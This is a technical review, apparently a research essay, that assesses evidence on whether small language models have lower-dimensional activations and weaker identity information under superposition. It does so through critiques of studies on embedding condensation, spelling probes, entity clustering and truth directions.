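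The number of prompts also limits F. Centred activations from 224 prompts span at most 223 directions, however wide the layer is. The earlier correction for sample size would put the true values for measured PRs of 33 and 65 at roughly 39 and 92. Small samples therefore make the differences between models look smaller, though correcting for this doesn't create a trend with width.

How closely D and S are related to prediction is also debatable. They are the leading principal components after removing a single direction, which was on average about 84 degrees from the main axes of variation for the fixed-answer prompts. Removing it can't change those axes much, so the result is mainly about the strongest directions of variation. More importantly for the conjecture, the smallest model has 7 billion parameters, so Guda's measurements provide little evidence about models with a few hundred million.

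### Embedding condensation

Small models do look different on another measure. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, computed the cosine between the activations at every pair of token positions in a text, and averaged the results over 100 passages from Wikipedia. In GPT-2, the cosines rose with depth until nearly all were close to 1, so the activations pointed in almost the same direction. Liu, Sun and colleagues call this growing alignment embedding condensation ("embeddings" is their term for the activations). Qwen3-0.6B showed a milder version of it. In the larger GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the cosines stayed moderate or declined gradually after an initial rise.

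To compare models, Liu, Sun and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine. This measures how steadily the cosine rises, regardless of how high it gets. A model whose average cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.12 without ever falling would score 1, the maximum. They also averaged the cosines over the last few layers and found a similar but weaker trend with model size. Some of the apparent difference between small and large models may therefore come from the choice of summary statistic.

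The paper's best evidence is a controlled experiment on four GPT-2-like models, each trained on a billion tokens, that differed only in the number of neurons inside the MLP. The models with larger MLPs condensed less, although the residual stream had the same width in all four. A model can therefore become more resistant to condensation without a wider residual stream.

Training doesn't seem to cause it either. In checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, the rise with depth was strongest before any training, and training eventually reversed it. This fits theoretical work showing that, under idealised conditions, the activations in a very deep transformer cluster at a single point. Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one's predictions, didn't reliably reduce the condensation. Distilled Qwen2.5 models condensed about as much as the ordinary versions,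 presumably because imitating outputs does little to directly constrain the geometry of the layers in between.

Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore added a dispersion loss, a training penalty that pushes activations apart:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi \tau}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the activations at positions $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the closest pairs. A parallel pair contributes 1 to the sum, and a pair at right angles contributes $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus a multiple of this penalty, calculated at every layer. With the penalty applied throughout pretraining, the average score on ten language tasks rose by 1.17 points, or 3.3%. The improvement suggests that condensation does some harm, but it is too small to show that condensation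 explains much of the gap between small and large models.

It also isn't clear that condensation lowers effective dimensionality. The cosines include the mean shared by all activations, which PR removes. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles. Every pair of activations has a cosine of 9/10. Removing the common vector would lower the cosines to zero without changing the PR or the information available to a probe with a constant term. The penalty could likewise lower the cosines by shrinking the shared mean, without making the activations for a teapot and a saucepan easier to tell apart.

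One of their alternative penalties is more relevant to the question. It standardises the coordinates and penalises the squared covariances between them, so lowering it directly raises the PR of the standardised activations. Comparing the two penalties on identity probes could help show whether the problem is the shared direction or the small number of independent directions.

### A few dominant directions

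There is better evidence that a few strong directions can hide useful structure in small models. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The directions that matter most for the language-model head's scores form a readout subspace. Xu's metric tests whether distances between a layer's activations match distances within this subspace better than those within random subspaces of the same size.

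At intermediate layers, the match peaked at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random baseline in all ten models. The match at late layers gradually disappeared during training in models with widths of up to 1024, even as their predictions kept improving, but persisted in models with widths of 2048 or more. Among the Pythia models, the dividing line falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

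Xu attributes the loss to a few dominant directions that move away from the readout subspace. Removing them restored the match, so they had only masked the structure. Xu interprets this as a trade-off forced by limited capacity. That is plausible, but the Pythia models also get deeper and gain parameters as they get wider, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in the middle layers of Pythia 160M, where fewer than 50 components explained 99% of the variance for shuffled sentences, contrary to the usual pattern. A few coordinates with extremely large values caused this, and raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced their effect. It is therefore worth recomputing a small model's PR without the top few components and checking whether identity margins change too.

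Xu's results can be reconciled with Guda's finding that the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation even in large models. Guda used the output vector of one predicted token at a time, while Xu used a whole subspace and compared it with random ones. Distances between activations can reflect differences among many possible next tokens even if the variance isn't concentrated along the predicted token's output vector.

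### Similarity between networks

Researchers have also found that the activations of smaller models tend to be less similar to those of other models. Superposition could explain this even if the small models have not lost any features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses common scores for comparing how two networks respond to the same inputs. One is representational similarity analysis, which lists the similarities between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists.

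Suppose both networks store the same $d$ independent, equally variable features, but along different directions. The score then depends on how closely their tables of feature overlaps agree. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself in both networks, so these $d$ entries match. If the directions are random, the overlaps between different features are unrelated across the two networks. They add about $d^2/m$ to the squared size of each table but nothing, on average, to the agreement between them. This gives

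$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{d}{d + d^2/m} = \frac{m}{m+d}$$

With 20,000 features, the score is 0.17 at a width of 4,096 and 0.025 at a width of 512. These scores equal the average feature dimensionalities calculated earlier, because both measure a feature's overlap with itself relative to its overlap with everything else.

Liu, Issa and colleagues suggest that smaller models look less alike because they compress their features more, even if the features are the same. In their simulations, two networks with identical features could score lower on similarity than two less compressed networks that shared only some of their features. When they trained SAEs to recover the known features, the similarity of the recovered features stayed near 1 until the layer became too narrow for recovery. They also report that in pretrained vision and language models, SAE latents are more similar across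 models than raw activations are.

This argument is a good reason not to treat dissimilar activations as evidence of lost information, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the trend with size. The formula assumes that two networks' feature directions are independent, and Liu, Issa and colleagues point out that this may not hold for networks with shared inductive biases. It also assumes that features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With 20,000 such features, the PR would be about 500 at a width of 512 and 3,400 at a width of 4,096. Guda's samples were too small to rule out such values, but Lee and colleagues used 10,000 sentences and found PRs below their TwoNN estimates. When a few directions carry most of the variance, they also dominate the similarity score, so a low score may mean only that two networks differ in those directions.

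A smaller model could also score lower because it never learned some of the features. Comparing raw activations and SAE latents at several model sizes could separate these explanations. The gap between the two scores should be widest for the smallest models if compression is responsible, while the latents of small models should remain dissimilar if features are missing.

### Are small models lower-dimensional?

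Small models have clearly lower absolute dimensionality only by measures that count weak directions. On ordinary text, the fitted line gives Pythia 70M about 2,900 fewer components at the 99% threshold than Pythia 6.9B. Some reduction was inevitable because Pythia 70M has a width of only 512. Nearest-neighbour estimates show a small and inconsistent reduction. Guda's results show no reduction in PR as size decreases among large models, and they don't extend to small ones.

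The comparison between models changes when each measure is divided by the model's width. The 99% count is a roughly constant fraction of width, but the other measures are a larger fraction in the smaller model.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour dimension, last MLP output, mean of nine datasets | GPT-2: 16.8 (2.2% of width) | GPT-2 XL: 19.6 (1.2%) |
| PR of D, open-ended prompts | Llama 8B: 9.3 (0.23%) | Llama 70B: 10.7 (0.13%) |
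| PR of F, fixed answers | Llama 8B: 40 (1.0%) | Llama 70B: 36 (0.4%) |

The larger shares in narrower models could reflect crowding, as conjectured, but they could also arise without any overlap between features. If the texts need about the same number of strong directions in every model, dividing that number by a smaller width gives a larger share.

The choice of texts often affects effective dimensionality more than the choice of model does. In Guda's experiment, switching from fixed answers to open-ended stories more than tripled the average PR of D, while doubling the width of Llama barely changed it. Small models might have lower effective dimensionality than large ones only on texts that require many fine distinctions. The prompts in these studies weren't designed to test this, since most of them vary in topic, wording or the answer to a question.

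None of these measurements uses identity centroids, so none directly tests the first part of the conjecture. Guda's S comes closest because it tracks which of 14 questions a prompt asks, but its principal components come from individual activations rather than averages over each question. Abrahao averaged activations by token, but measured how much variance identity explains, not how many directions it occupies. The sentences that Lee and colleagues generated would work fairly well for a direct test. They mention 50 different animals, each in about 200 sentences, and one version of the grammar chooses the other words independently. Averaging the activations for each animal would give 50 centroids within a single category, in seven models trained on the same data. But every sentence names its animal, so the centroids might differ merely because the names do.

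## Identity information in models of different sizes

The second part of the conjecture predicts that activations for similar items lie closer to a probe's boundary in small models than in large ones. A good test needs texts that describe an item without naming it. Cárdenas Piepereit's study of three small models comes closest to such a test. Other researchers have used more models, but they measured how well the models represent a word's letters, the word itself, or the person or place it refers to.

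### Objects described without their names

Cárdenas Piepereit used 200 concrete nouns, each with a description and a paraphrase that leave out the noun. Language-model agents wrote the texts and ran the experiments. The models studied were Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

One measure starts with a prompt that gives the description and ends with "This object is called". It compares the activation at the last token with the activation after a sentence that contains the name. The correct name is ranked against ten others of similar familiarity and token count. The score is the reciprocal of its rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 1/2. Guessing would average 0.27.

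| | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name among 11, at 50% depth | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Correct name among 11, at 75% depth | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Correct paraphrase among 200, middle layers | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about identity, because the ten competing names mostly come from other categories. If the 200 objects fell into 20 equal categories, an activation that carried only category information would score about 0.90.

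The third row reports a harder test. The activation is averaged over the description's tokens, and the object's own paraphrase has to outrank the paraphrases of all 199 other objects. With 20 equal-sized categories, knowing only the category would give a score of 0.29. The same test on the models' input embeddings gave between 0.26 and 0.33, so shared wording can't explain much of the result either. All three models therefore carry a lot of identity information, and the two larger ones seem to carry more, but three models from three families aren't enough to establish a trend with size.

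### Telling an object from a close rival

Each object also has a close rival, such as a saucepan for a teapot, with its own description. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the two descriptions by activation patching, which meant copying the model's activations from a run with a description into a run with an uninformative one. He then measured how likely the model was to produce the object's name. The results are in nats, and an advantage of one nat makes the name about 2.7 times as likely.

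In one version of the test, Cárdenas Piepereit copied the activations at all of the description's tokens. Halfway through the network, the object's own description had an advantage of 0.83 to 3.86 nats over the rival's, depending on the model and the type of description. At 75% depth, the advantage was still 0.48 to 0.85 nats in Qwen2 and SmolLM2. In Phi-3, it had vanished for the descriptions (0.03 nats) and the paraphrases (−0.03 nats), and was 0.21 nats for a third set of texts taken from a dictionary. He considers this consistent with the activations at that depth carrying information about the object's category rather than the specific object. If so, identity information would have faded in Phi-3, the largest of the three models, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

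His other version of the test, which copies only the activation at the last token of the prompt, suggests a different explanation. At the same depth in Phi-3, the name was about 70 times as likely with the object's own description as with the rival's, a difference of 4.28 nats. So Phi-3 still had the identity information, but at the last token. Copying the description's tokens probably had little effect because the model had already moved the relevant information out of them. Even an unrelated object's description was only 1.11 nats worse than the correct one when he copied those tokens, compared with 13.11 nats when he copied the last token.

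The advantage at the last token was 0.70 nats in one of the two smaller models and 0.81 nats in the other. These values don't establish an effect of model size because, as Cárdenas Piepereit warns, nats aren't comparable between models that split words into tokens differently.

### Objects the models couldn't name

Qwen2 correctly named only 30 of the 200 objects, SmolLM2 148 and Phi-3 138. The models could still pick the correct description out of four for some of the objects they failed to name. Cárdenas Piepereit asked whether the activations for these objects were less distinct than those for objects the models could name. He paired these objects with named ones of similar familiarity and compared their scores on the paraphrase test.

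| Model | Pairs | Failed objects | Named objects | Adjusted difference, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.33 (−3.67 to 2.90) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.78 | 0.93 | −0.63 (−1.40 to 0.14) |
| Phi-3-mini | 34 | 0.87 | 0.83 | +0.27 (−0.29 to 0.75) |

The adjustment corrects for remaining differences between paired objects, such as word frequency. In SmolLM2, the failed objects were less distinct, and the difference was significant in the planned test. But the interval includes zero, and input embeddings alone gave a difference of −0.38, so part of the deficit comes from the wording of the descriptions. In Phi-3, the planned test ruled out a deficit of more than 0.3 standard deviations. A capacity limit should be most visible in Qwen2, but that model had too few pairs for a useful result.

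### The capacity explanation

Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that SmolLM2 and Phi-3 may differ in representational capacity. A small model might represent an object and its name along strongly overlapping directions, so when the name is hard to retrieve, the activation for the description would also be less distinct. A larger model could keep the representations of the object and its name apart.

He rightly calls this an untested conjecture, since the models differ in family and training data as well as size, and Phi-3 ran with its weights rounded to 4 bits. He also considers the SmolLM2 deficit too fragile to need much explanation. Removing the directions associated with the name reduced the deficit from −0.63 to −0.46 standard deviations. This is compatible with the conjecture, but the procedure removes only two directions.

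The two models differ by 0.90 standard deviations, but this difference is uncertain because a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a margin of error of about 0.93. Cárdenas Piepereit proposes repeating the study within one model family, for example at about 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters, and expects the deficit to shrink as the models get larger.

His conjecture is also narrower than the one about teapots and saucepans. It concerns overlap between an object and its own name, and a model could separate the object from its name perfectly but still confuse it with similar objects.

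### Letters stored with a word and letters on request

The largest comparison across sizes concerns spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for properties such as a word's last letter. This is a fine detail that a model might lose when it represents many features in few dimensions, though it doesn't identify the word, since many words end in "t".

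The study distinguished what a model stores with a word from what it produces when asked. It measured stored information by probing the tokens of a word such as "cat" in a sentence that merely mentions it. It measured requested information by probing the last token of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. It tested every probe on words the probe hadn't seen in training, then subtracted a floor from the probe's accuracy. The floor is the best accuracy a classifier could reach from the word's length and its set of letters.

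With three example sentences in the prompt and no question, the final token seemed to retain half of the last-letter information when accuracy was measured against always guessing the most common letter, but it retained none when accuracy was measured against the floor.

The stored information was above the floor in every model, and about 70% of it was already in the token embedding. The amount stored didn't grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066) and slightly negative for the first and most frequent letters. With only 16 models, the rough 95% interval for the last-letter correlation is about zero to 0.78, so information about the last letter may still grow substantially with size.

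The requested information grew with model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the accuracy gain from asking the question by 13 percentage points for the last letter and 19 for the most frequent letter. The trend also held within model families. It appeared only in the later layers, and in the first quarter of the network, asking helped about as much in small models as in large ones.

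| Accuracy above the floor, last letter | Stored with the word | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31 points | 26 points |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 34 points | 43 points |

The stored information was hardly worse in small models, which is some evidence against the idea that overlapping features make letters unreadable there. However, the early layers that hold most of this information may be less crowded than later ones. The results fit better with the idea that larger models do more with the information they have. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal comes from computation, from combining a word's tokens, or from a change of format that makes the letter easier to read with a linear probe.

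The objects show a similar pattern. At 62.5% depth, the activation at the last token favoured an object's own description over its rival's by 1.39 nats in Phi-3, but didn't favour it at all in the two smaller models. Identity information may therefore reach the place where the model uses it earlier in a larger network. That would produce a trend with model size even if small models stored the information equally well.

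### A trend that a ceiling produced

Acharya and colleagues also compared each probe with the model's own answers. For the last letter, the probe was 42 points more accurate than the model in the three smallest models and 1 point more accurate in the three largest. Letters that a model encodes but can't output thus seem to be common in small models and rare in large ones.

But in the largest models the probe's accuracy was already 99% to 100%, which left little room for a large gap. The logit scale removes this ceiling by replacing an accuracy $p$ with $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% are 20 points apart, while 99% and 97% are only 2 points apart, but on the logit scale the differences are 0.98 and 1.12. On this scale, the correlation between the last-letter gap and model size weakened from −0.81 to −0.31 and was no longer significant.

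The same ceiling affects any comparison of identity probes that relies on accuracy or rank, which is one reason to prefer normalised margins.

### Words that fade with depth

A lexeme is a word regardless of its grammatical form, so "walk" and "walked" are the same lexeme. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compares probes for lexemes with probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, in 19 models on English text. The lexeme probes were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers and became less accurate with depth, while the inflection probes stayed near 90% or above throughout. So within a single network, fine detail becomes harder to read with depth while a coarse category stays readable, as the conjecture predicts for smaller networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there are far more lexeme classes than inflection classes.

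Decoder models with more than 5 billion parameters kept a higher lexeme accuracy in deep layers than smaller ones. This agrees with the conjecture, but size isn't the only difference between the groups. The smaller models are GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the larger ones are Pythia, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion tokens and Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion.

In Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, lexeme accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and tended to fall as training went on. The width stayed the same, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the exact current word is of little use in later layers for predicting the next token, and the model replaces it with more useful information.

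Non-linear probes were only slightly more accurate than linear ones, which is weak evidence against superposition. If superposition had hidden the lexemes from a linear probe, a good non-linear decoder should have recovered many more of them. But the non-linear probe had 64 hidden units, so it had to represent every distinction between lexemes with 64 numbers, while the linear probe could use the full width of the layer.

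The lexeme probes' selectivity was close to zero, so *Model Internal Sleuthing* attributes the high early accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But its control task gives every word form a random label, which for an identity probe mostly renames the classes. One would therefore expect low selectivity even if the activations represented word identity perfectly.

The paper also gives an example of linear probes working despite low effective dimensionality. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few components dominate the variance. Probe accuracy remained high in these layers, but adding a direction to an activation to change a word's inflection became less effective.

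### Narrow layers and shared directions

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models of three sizes within each of two families, Pythia and OPT-BabyLM. The widths in each family were 768, 1,024 and 2,048. The OPT-BabyLM models learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters.

They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word in each class, they averaged the activations over at least ten occurrences and split the result into

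- a word component, shared by "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb;
- a class component, shared by all nouns or all verbs;
- an interaction, which is whatever remains and is specific to "walk" as a verb.

They estimated each component from two separate halves of the data to keep noise from inflating it.

Words accounted for 19% to 38% of the variance between activations, classes for 1% to 3%, interactions for 2% to 8%, and context for most of the rest. Because the word appears in the text, the word component partly reflects the word's token embedding.

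The word and class components were nearly orthogonal. For nouns and verbs, 0.35% to 0.67% of the word components' squared length lay along the class direction. Houghton and colleagues divide this overlap by the value expected by chance and get ratios from 3.9 to 13.0, which increase with model width. They conclude that wider models use the extra dimensions to represent more of the language instead of separating the same components more cleanly.

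The ratio doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the overlap expected by chance, $1/m$, falls from 0.13% at a width of 768 to 0.05% at a width of 2,048. If the overlap stayed constant at 0.5%, the ratio would still rise from 3.8 in the narrowest models to 10.2 in the widest.

Overlap also depends on how one scales the coordinates. Houghton and colleagues standardised the coordinates to keep a few very large ones from dominating. Suppose the word direction $(1, 1)$ and the class direction $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal before rescaling. If the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, dividing by these gives $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. The cosine between the rescaled directions is −0.6, so 36% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The reported overlaps therefore describe the rescaled activations and may not match the overlaps in the original activations, which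 the model computes with.

Their experiments on artificial languages isolate the effect of width much better. They trained small networks with hidden layers of 8 to 256 neurons to predict the next token from a word, its class and its context. In networks with a ReLU, halving the width raised the overlap between the word and class components by about 47%, relative to chance. Narrow networks also represented less of the interaction. Purely linear networks didn't show the same increase in overlap.

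So a narrow layer can force components onto shared directions, as the conjecture supposes. But the word component made up a slightly larger share of the total in narrow networks, while the interaction's share was smaller, so word identity wasn't the first thing lost. These shares are relative, so the word component could still have become harder to read. Also, every word appears in every class, whereas a teapot is always a vessel. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a narrow layer would lose the information that something is a teapot before the information that it is a vessel.

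### Thousands of entities in 20 dimensions

Names of people, places and organisations provide a stricter test of identity, because a name can be ambiguous and one thing can have several names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used about 160,000 sentences that mention about 7,800 entities, and gave each model every sentence twice so that the second mention could reflect the whole sentence.

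They then measured how well mentions of the same entity clustered around a common centroid, separately from other entities. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names such as "Oxford", which can be a city or a university, and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama 2 7B, both scores peaked around layer 8 of 32.

Most of this information fits in very few dimensions. Sakata and colleagues used the entity labels to find the 20 directions that best separate the entities. In those dimensions, Llama 2 7B scored 0.90, 3% below its score in all 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe also reached about 0.9.

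Twenty dimensions can hold 7,800 entities because an entity doesn't need a direction of its own. If each of 20 coordinates can be high or low, they have about a million combinations, and a linear probe can separate any one of them from all the others. A model could therefore have a low effective dimensionality and still distinguish thousands of individuals, as long as the mentions of each one stay close together.

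Random vectors scored almost zero in 20 dimensions but nearly perfectly in high-dimensional spaces, probably because each mention contributes to its own entity's centroid. With ten mentions per entity, a random vector of length 1 has an inner product of about 0.1 with its own centroid. Its inner products with other centroids vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in 20 dimensions and 0.005 in 4,096, so even random vectors are easy to match to their centroids in the larger space. Comparing models at their full widths would therefore have favoured the wider ones, and Sakata and colleagues were right to use 20 dimensions throughout. The wider models still had an advantage, because they had more directions from which to choose the 20.

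Llama 2 7B and 13B are the only two models from the same family, so the study can't reveal much about size.

### Do identity margins shrink in small models?

These studies base their conclusions on accuracy, rank, clustering, overlap or the probability of a name, not on margins, so they don't directly test the second part of the conjecture.

Some probe accuracies can be roughly converted into margins. Houghton and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the noun uses of a word such as "walk" from its verb uses, after removing the component shared by all nouns and verbs. Accuracy was 90% in the largest BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model. If the probe scores are Gaussian, these accuracies correspond to average normalised margins of about 1.3 and 1.6. But they ran this test only on the largest model in each family, so the results don't show whether the margin changes with model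 size.

The best-supported trend is that letter information available on request increases with model size, both across 16 models and within families. The increase seems to come from processing in the later layers, since the information stored with the word grows little, if at all. Larger models also do better on several measures for whole words and described objects, but the models compared also differ in family, training data and sometimes numerical precision. The entity study has too few related models to show a trend.

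Part (ii) is therefore plausible but unproven, and finding that accuracy rises with model size would not be enough to confirm it. Accuracy can rise even if interference stays the same, because the distance between two items grows or because a larger model brings the relevant information to the probed token sooner.

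## Separating superposition from other explanations

Many things besides superposition can bring activations closer to a probe's boundary, and most of them involve no overlap between features. Existing measurements can rule out some of these, but ruling out others requires an experiment that changes the number of active features, the decoder or the width.

### What else could shrink the margin

A small model may never have learned the item. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, in OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J. Across kinds of fact, how often the subject and object appear together in the training data correlates strongly with how well a linear map can get from one to the other inside the model. Once the average count for a kind of fact passes some threshold, a good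 linear map is very likely, even early in training. A colander could therefore lack a direction of its own in a model of any width, because the training texts seldom mention colanders. Its centroid would then differ from a saucepan's only through the wording of the descriptions.

A model may also learn an item but give it a short individual component, perhaps because the difference between a teapot and a saucepan rarely affects the next token. The centroids then lie closer together, while the spread around them stays the same.

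Condensation towards a common direction is easier to rule out. Centring and rescaling the activations undo it, so it can't lower a normalised margin by itself.

Another possibility is that the network keeps the category and discards the individual's identity because its later layers use only the category. If so, identity should be readable in the early layers and fade with depth, as lexeme information does.

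The code for identity could also be non-linear. Suppose teapots sit at +1 or −1 along some direction, depending on the context, and saucepans sit at 0. If the two contexts are equally common, both centroids are at 0, so a linear probe can't separate the items, but a rule that squares the coordinate separates them perfectly. The linear probe fails here even though the code doesn't overlap with any other feature.

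Information that seems to be missing at one token is sometimes present at another. In the naming study, Phi-3 seemed to have lost the identity of objects at the tokens describing them, but that information was still present at the last token of the prompt.

Finally, the measurement may be flawed. Models with different tokenisers split the same description into different pieces, so the last token may cover different text in each model. Rounding a model's weights to save memory adds small errors to its activations in many directions. A probe can also do badly because it was trained on too few texts or with too strong a regularisation penalty.

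The table shows the change each explanation would cause on its own in a small model compared with a large one, after centring and rescaling. Bold marks the cells where a rival explanation predicts the same change as superposition.

| Explanation | Distance between centroids | Spread along the probe | PR of all activations, as a share of width | Normalised margin | Advantage of non-linear decoders |
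|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Same | Larger | Higher | Smaller | Larger |
| Never learned | Near zero | Same | Slightly lower | **Smaller** | None |
| Weak individual component | Smaller | Same | Slightly lower | **Smaller** | Same |
| Condensation | **Same** | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Individual discarded | Near zero | Same | Slightly lower | **Smaller** | None |
| Non-linear code | Smaller | **Larger** | Same | **Smaller** | **Larger** |
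| Another layer or token | Smaller | Same | Depends on the place | **Smaller** | None |
| Rounded weights | **Same** | **Larger** | **Higher** | **Smaller** | Same |
| Poor probe | **Same** | Depends on the probe | Same | **Smaller** | Unreliable |

The margin is nearly useless for choosing between these explanations, because all of them except condensation predict a smaller margin. The PR isn't much better, because a narrow model's PR can be a larger share of its width even when its features don't overlap.

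The distance between centroids is the most informative column. It can be compared across models by dividing the distance between two items in the same category by the distance between two categories. This ratio is 0.29 when $a = 0.3$ and 0.11 when $a = 0.11$, whatever the scale of the activations. Interference does not change the ratio, provided the estimate corrects for noise in the centroids.

The effects of rounded weights most closely resemble those of superposition, but running the model at full precision is an easy way to check for them. A non-linear code is harder to rule out because, like superposition, it gives non-linear decoders an advantage.

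### True and false statements about unknown facts

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026) shows how easily one can mistake missing knowledge for superposition. Vicidomini paired statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and recorded the activation of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the full stop. The truth axis is the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Its score is the AUC, the probability that a random true statement lies further along the axis than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

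The comparison uses 45 pairs of common facts and 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure ones. When Vicidomini gave the model 200 CounterFact prompts to complete, it produced the right answer for 32% of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The axis separates true from false statements less well on CounterFact than on common facts.
2. A linear probe that uses the whole activation beats the axis by 0.051 on common facts and by 0.062 on CounterFact, so more of the truth signal lies off the axis when the model doesn't know the facts.
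3. Where the model doesn't know the facts, the clouds of true and false statements overlap.
4. A known fact has a clean direction for its truth, while the weak signal for an unknown fact stays spread over many superposed features.

The measurements don't support Vicidomini's conclusion that the overlap is "the observable signature of unresolved superposition". The axis and the probe are both linear, so the difference between them can't reveal anything that only a non-linear decoder could read. The probe would also outperform the axis if three perpendicular directions each carried part of the truth signal, with no overlap between features.

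Missing knowledge predicts the same results. Suppose the model represents 60% of the CounterFact facts exactly as clearly as the common ones and has no truth signal at all for the other 40%, whose statements all land around the middle of the axis. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the AUC of the axis is a weighted average of three kinds of comparison:

- In 36% of comparisons, the model has learned both facts, and the AUC is 0.938, as for common facts.
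- In 48%, it has learned only one of them, and the AUC is 0.779.
- In 16%, it has learned neither, and the AUC is 0.5.

The same calculation works for the probe.

| | Truth axis | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts, measured | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, measured | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact, if the model never learned 40% of the facts | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.064 |

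One adjustable number, the 60% of facts that the model is assumed to have learned, reproduces both measured values and the slightly larger difference between them. This fit doesn't prove that the model never learned the other facts, and 60% is well above the 32% that the model could produce. But Vicidomini describes the 32% as a lower bound, and telling a true statement from a false one is easier than completing a statement. At the least, the overlap and the larger difference aren't evidence for superposition over missing knowledge.

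Vicidomini also uses CounterFact inconsistently, first as the source of unknown facts to compare with common ones, and later, citing its AUC of 0.795, as an example of known facts with their own direction. The distance between CounterFact's true and false centroids is only 0.55 times the spread of the clouds, and Vicidomini treats any ratio below one as overlap.

The results for other models are no more helpful. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the difference between probe and axis falls as the share of known facts rises. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models but not for the Granite or Gemma 2 models. In the two Granite models, the difference rises from 0.144 to 0.150 as the share rises from 26% to 34%. In the two Gemma 2 models, the difference is 0.007 for the one that produces fewer of the facts and 0.098 for the other. Narrower models don't consistently have larger differences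 either. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a width of 896 and a difference of 0.057, while Llama 3.2 3B has a width of 3,072 and a difference of 0.118.

Elsewhere in the paper, Vicidomini accepts the simpler explanation. He states that a model has no truth direction for a fact it doesn't know. He also warns that when a model lacks an ability, the resulting noise is easy to mistake for a complex or distributed representation.

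A better test would sort each CounterFact pair by whether the model can pick the true statement, and compare pairs of the same kind. For the facts the model fails on, the true and false centroids should coincide if the model lacks the knowledge, but stay apart while the spread grows if the cause is superposition.

### Doubling the number of active features

Interference grows with the number of active features, $k$, but the length of a short individual component doesn't depend on what else the text mentions. An artificial case with known features shows how to use this difference. Suppose each of three layers has 50 active features at baseline and noise from other sources with a variance of 0.01. If this noise is independent of the interference, the variances add, as Vompa also assumes.

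- Layer A has a width of 512, stores 20,000 features along random directions, and has individual components of length 0.30.
- Layer B has a width of 512 and stores 400 features at right angles, so it has no interference. Its individual components have length 0.09.
- Layer C has a width of 4096, stores 20,000 features along random directions, and has individual components of length 0.14.

| | A: superposition | B: weak component, no overlap | C: weak component, some overlap |
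|---|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between centroids | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Spread with 50 active features | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Margin with 50 active features** | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.65** |
| Spread with 100 active features | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| **Margin with 100 active features** | **0.47** | **0.65** | **0.52** |
| Margin with all interference removed | 2.12 | 0.65 | 0.96 |

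At baseline, a probe misclassifies 26% of texts in every layer, so its accuracy and margin don't indicate the cause of these errors. Doubling the number of active features lowers the margin by 28% in layer A but doesn't change it in layer B.

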